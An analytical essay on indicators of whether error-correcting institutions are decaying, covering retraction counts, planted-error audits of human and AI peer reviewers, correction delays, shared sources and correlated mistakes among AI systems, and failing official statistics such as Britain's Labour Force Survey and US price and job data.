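An institution often loses people before it loses accuracy, so staff numbers can give an early warning. The campaign group Rebuild Local News and the media database company Muck Rack estimated that the United States had 8.2 local journalists per 100,000 residents in 2025, compared with about 40 in 2002. A comparable measure for peer review is how many people an editor has to invite to get one review. Publons, a company that tracked reviewing, put this number at 1.9 in 2013 and 2.4 in 2017.

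Neither series measures what the remaining people achieve. Editors whose software suggests dozens of reviewers may get more refusals even if researchers are as willing to review as ever. AI makes staff numbers an even weaker guide to results, because one reviewer with a good checking tool might catch more errors than three without it.

### Why retraction counts mislead

Counting the errors an institution catches seems closer to measuring its work, but the count doesn't reliably track how many errors there are. *Can I trust this paper?* reports that journals retracted over 4,000 papers in 2022, over 10,000 in 2023 and about 5,000 in 2024. The amount of fraud in science is unlikely to have risen and fallen that sharply.

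The publisher Hindawi withdrew more than 8,000 papers in a clean-up in 2022 and 2023. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* counts 408 retractions in nursing over 25 years, 271 of them in 2023, and attributes 254 to Hindawi's clean-up.

The number of retractions, like the count of court cases with invented citations, can rise because errors increase or because policing improves. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports 119 retractions in October 2026 at a journal that had stopped taking submissions in July 2025, so the count reflects old papers. The journal *Biomedicine & Pharmacotherapy* retracted 136 papers in 2026 after its publisher, Elsevier, reviewed its contents (Retraction Watch, *Elsevier journal previously targeted by paper mills has retracted 136 papers*, 2026). Judged by retractions,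 both journals now look worse than one whose editors never checked its published papers.

*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) found 320 retractions per 10,000 papers at Hindawi and about four at Elsevier. Nobody can tell from these rates how much of the difference comes from worse papers at Hindawi and how much from a more thorough search for bad ones.

Running the same search on papers from different years is more informative. *To Err Is Human*, the study that used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in machine-learning papers, did this for several conferences. At NeurIPS, the number of mistakes it found per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The same program read every paper, so a better checker can't explain the rise. Authors may have made more mistakes, reviewers may have caught fewer, or papers may have become longer. Judging how well the reviewers are doing requires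 knowing how many errors were in the papers they received.

### Planting errors on purpose

In a *planted-error audit*, an auditor puts known errors into otherwise ordinary work, submits it for checking and measures the share that the checkers catch. Törnberg suggests using manuscripts with planted errors to test institutions run by AI agents, but medical journals were testing human reviewers this way long before.

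In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each altered to contain nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper. Some then received training, which helped only slightly. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0.

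In 2013, the journalist John Bohannon tested whole journals by sending 304 open-access journals versions of a spoof drug study with flaws that a competent reviewer should have spotted. By the time he published the results, 157 had accepted it and 98 had rejected it. Only 36 submissions drew comments that recognised the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway, failures that an audit of the reviewers alone would have missed.

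Researchers have tested AI reviewers in the same way. Litvak (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 systems. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints from astrophysics and machine learning. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers, each with one error in a finding, result or conclusion.

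| Audit | Checker | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | Human reviewers, first paper | 29% of major errors |
| Litvak | Best AI system | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Best AI system | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | Best AI system | 81% |
| *ProReviewer* | Best AI system | 27% |

These figures can't be used to rank people against machines, because each team planted different errors. A journal would have to plant errors of similar difficulty every year to learn whether its reviewers were getting worse, and it would need several kinds. All seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were omissions, such as a deleted assurance that the researchers had reported all their measures. Reviewers who relied on such tools could catch wrong numbers and still overlook what a paper leaves out.

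Someone who objects to every sentence will catch every planted error, so an audit also needs papers without planted errors. Litvak did not measure false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues also gave the systems unaltered copies, and most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

The main drawback is the amount of reviewer time needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, an auditor would need about 390 planted errors before the fall and as many after it. At four errors per paper, that is roughly 100 papers a year. If two reviewers each spent ten hours on every paper, the audit would take 2,000 hours a year of reviewers' time, which journals are already short of. Publishers could share the work, but a single small journal could not do it alone.

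The errors also have to stay secret. Litvak acknowledges that publishing the test ended its usefulness. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that nobody can find an artificial error by searching online, but a reviewer who found the original paper could compare the two versions. Reviewers may also read more carefully if they know about the test. *The present and future of peer review* mentions that some scientists resist any auditing.

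The Houston Forensic Science Center has shown that secret audits can be part of ordinary work. In 2015 it began slipping mock cases into its analysts' workload. By the end of 2018 the analysts had completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests. A journal that planted fake papers in the same way would also need a reliable way to withdraw them before publication, or readers might take their claims as real, as happened with the invented disease bixonimania.

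Published audits of newsrooms and fact-checkers are hard to find. An auditor could test a fact-checking organisation by giving it a mix of claims already known to be true or false. Sending false tips to reporters would be riskier, because a reporter might publish one.

### How fast and how far corrections travel

Journals retract papers an average of three years after publication, according to LaLIST's *Les articles de recherche erronés devraient être rétractés plus rapidement* (2026), a French summary of a report from the US National Academies. Oppenlaender found that the median delay was 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society, and 4.3 years at PLoS. But about 94% of IEEE's retractions came with little or no explanation, so readers often can't tell what was wrong.

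These averages leave out errors that nobody corrected. Suppose a journal corrects 50 easy errors after one year and 50 hard ones after four, an average of 2.5 years. If it stops correcting the hard ones, the average falls to one year and the journal appears to have improved. If a new editor then retracts a batch of ten-year-old frauds, the average rises and the journal appears to have become slower. The average can also change because the kinds of error change. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) cites older studies in which retractions took 28 to 40 months for misconduct and 23 to 24 for honest mistakes.

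It would be better to measure a journal's response time from the date of each complaint and to include complaints that are still open. The National Academies want editors to finish most cases within 25 weeks of learning about a problem. LaLIST adds that editors should assess the complaint within four weeks and put a notice on the article within 12, and that journals should publish their performance. The share of complaints resolved within 25 weeks would fall if a journal abandoned its hard cases. Editors could still raise that share by dismissing complaints too quickly, so outsiders would need to recheck a sample of the dismissals.

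A correction also has to reach the people who saw the error. *Retracted, but still cited* (Thornhill, 2026) counted other papers' citations to retracted work and found that 33.4% of those with a usable date came after the retraction. There were 50,629 such citations in 2024. But the share ranges from 18.7% to 45.0% depending on the cutoff the researcher chooses, since a paper published a month after a retraction was probably written before it. Some citations also criticise the retracted paper. And 43% of the 2024 citations were to papers retracted in 2023, a year of mass retractions, so this measure too looks worse when journals police errors more actively.

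For news, the ideal measure would be the share of people who saw a false story and later saw its correction. Social media companies have the viewing records needed to calculate it, but outsiders usually don't.

### How many sources lie behind many reports

Ten news reports are worth little more than one if they all come from the same press release. The Pew Research Center examined this in Baltimore in 2009 by following six major stories across 53 local news outlets for a week. About 83% of the reports contained no new information, and most of the new information came from newspapers. The main flaw of this measure is that tracing stories takes so much work that nobody does it every year.

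For AI, it is easier to look for shared mistakes. Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Planted errors can provide the same kind of evidence. Given their individual scores, the 11 systems in Litvak's test would all have missed the same error about once in 6,500 errors if they had missed errors independently. Instead, all 11 missed the same error seven times in 100. This doesn't prove that they learned from the same sources, because some errors may be hard for everyone, and several of the systems were versions of the same model. But it shows that counting 11 favourable reviews as 11 separate opinions would be misleading.

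### Slower recovery as a warning

Ecologists have looked for a more general warning sign, which they call *critical slowing down*. A lake or forest close to a sudden change often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, because the forces that normally restore it have weakened. As recovery slows, each measurement becomes more like the previous one and the measurements tend to swing more widely, so researchers can look for these signs without knowing what disturbed the system.

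Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011) tested the idea by gradually adding predatory bass to a lake in Michigan until its food web changed. Measurements of the algae gave a warning more than a year before the change was complete.

The signal has done much worse in ordinary monitoring. Sarah Burthe and colleagues (2016) searched 126 long-term records of aquatic species for warnings and for abrupt changes in abundance. With rising variance as the warning, a change followed a warning in only 9% of cases. Another 53% had a warning but no change, and 38% had a change without a warning. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings (2012) had already pointed out that researchers who study only systems known to have collapsed will find convincing warnings by chance.

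In the model of false belief with feedback, the share of believers also recovers more slowly from disturbances as correction weakens. If random events keep disturbing it, the correlation between one year's deviation and the next rises from 0.84 with correction at full strength to 0.97 at quarter strength. But an estimate from 20 yearly polls would have a margin of error of about 0.24, which is too large to detect the change reliably.

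Correction times are more promising because a journal deals with many errors every year, and each is a small disturbance whose recovery somebody can time. These times should also lengthen before an institution fails, because delays grow faster as its workload nears capacity. Suppose an office can investigate 100 complaints a month, and they arrive at random and vary in difficulty. In the standard queueing model, the average time from complaint to decision is 1/(100 − *a*) months, where *a* is the number of complaints arriving each month. That is a day and a half at 80 complaints, six days at 95, and a month at 99. At 100 or more, the backlog grows without limit. A manager who saw the time quadruple would have some warning before the office was overwhelmed.

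Slower correction is, by itself, poor evidence that an institution is about to fail. *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality* (Margalida and Colomer, 2016) studied corrections in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* from 1993 to 2014 and found that the time to correction rose significantly. None of the three journals collapsed. Editors may have been overloaded, but they may also have taken on harder cases or investigated more carefully. A slowdown is still a good reason to run a planted-error audit. Watching for slowdowns also gives no warning of sudden events, such as a council's decision to close a laboratory.

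### When official statistics fail

Some of these indicators depend on institutions that can themselves decay. Pew's count of American newspaper jobs, for example, relies on a survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If that survey deteriorated, it would be harder to tell what was happening to newsrooms.

Britain lost reliable employment figures for a time because too few people answered its Labour Force Survey. About half of the households selected took part in the early 2010s, but only 17.3% did in the third quarter of 2023. That October the Office for National Statistics suspended its usual unemployment estimates, and the Bank of England had to set interest rates without them. The response rate had been falling for years, which was ample warning. Its main flaw as a warning sign is that a survey with few respondents can still be accurate if they resemble the people who didn't answer.

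The American consumer price index has a more direct indicator of decay. When staff can't collect a price, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates it, preferably from similar goods in the same area. The share of estimates based on less similar goods or other places rose from about 10% in 2024 to 35% in June 2025, after staff shortages led the bureau to cut back its collection. The bureau therefore had less evidence for the inflation rate, although this doesn't show that the rate was wrong. Outsiders could see the problem only because the bureau published the figure.

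In August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 258,000 fewer jobs in May and June than it had first estimated. Donald Trump dismissed its head the same day, claiming the figures were rigged. The revision was a correction of the kind statisticians routinely make as more employers reply. Treating corrections as proof of failure gives statisticians a reason to stop making them, and retraction counts can be misread in the same way. Two months later, a government shutdown kept the bureau from surveying households, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025.

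Private estimates exposed Argentina's false inflation figures, and a comparison with other countries strengthened the evidence. Cavallo (2013) collected online supermarket prices in five Latin American countries between 2007 and 2011. Inflation calculated from these prices was close to the official rate in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but nearly three times the official rate in Argentina. The agreement in the other four countries made it hard to blame the method for the gap in Argentina. An outside series is therefore most useful if it starts while the official figures are still reliable.
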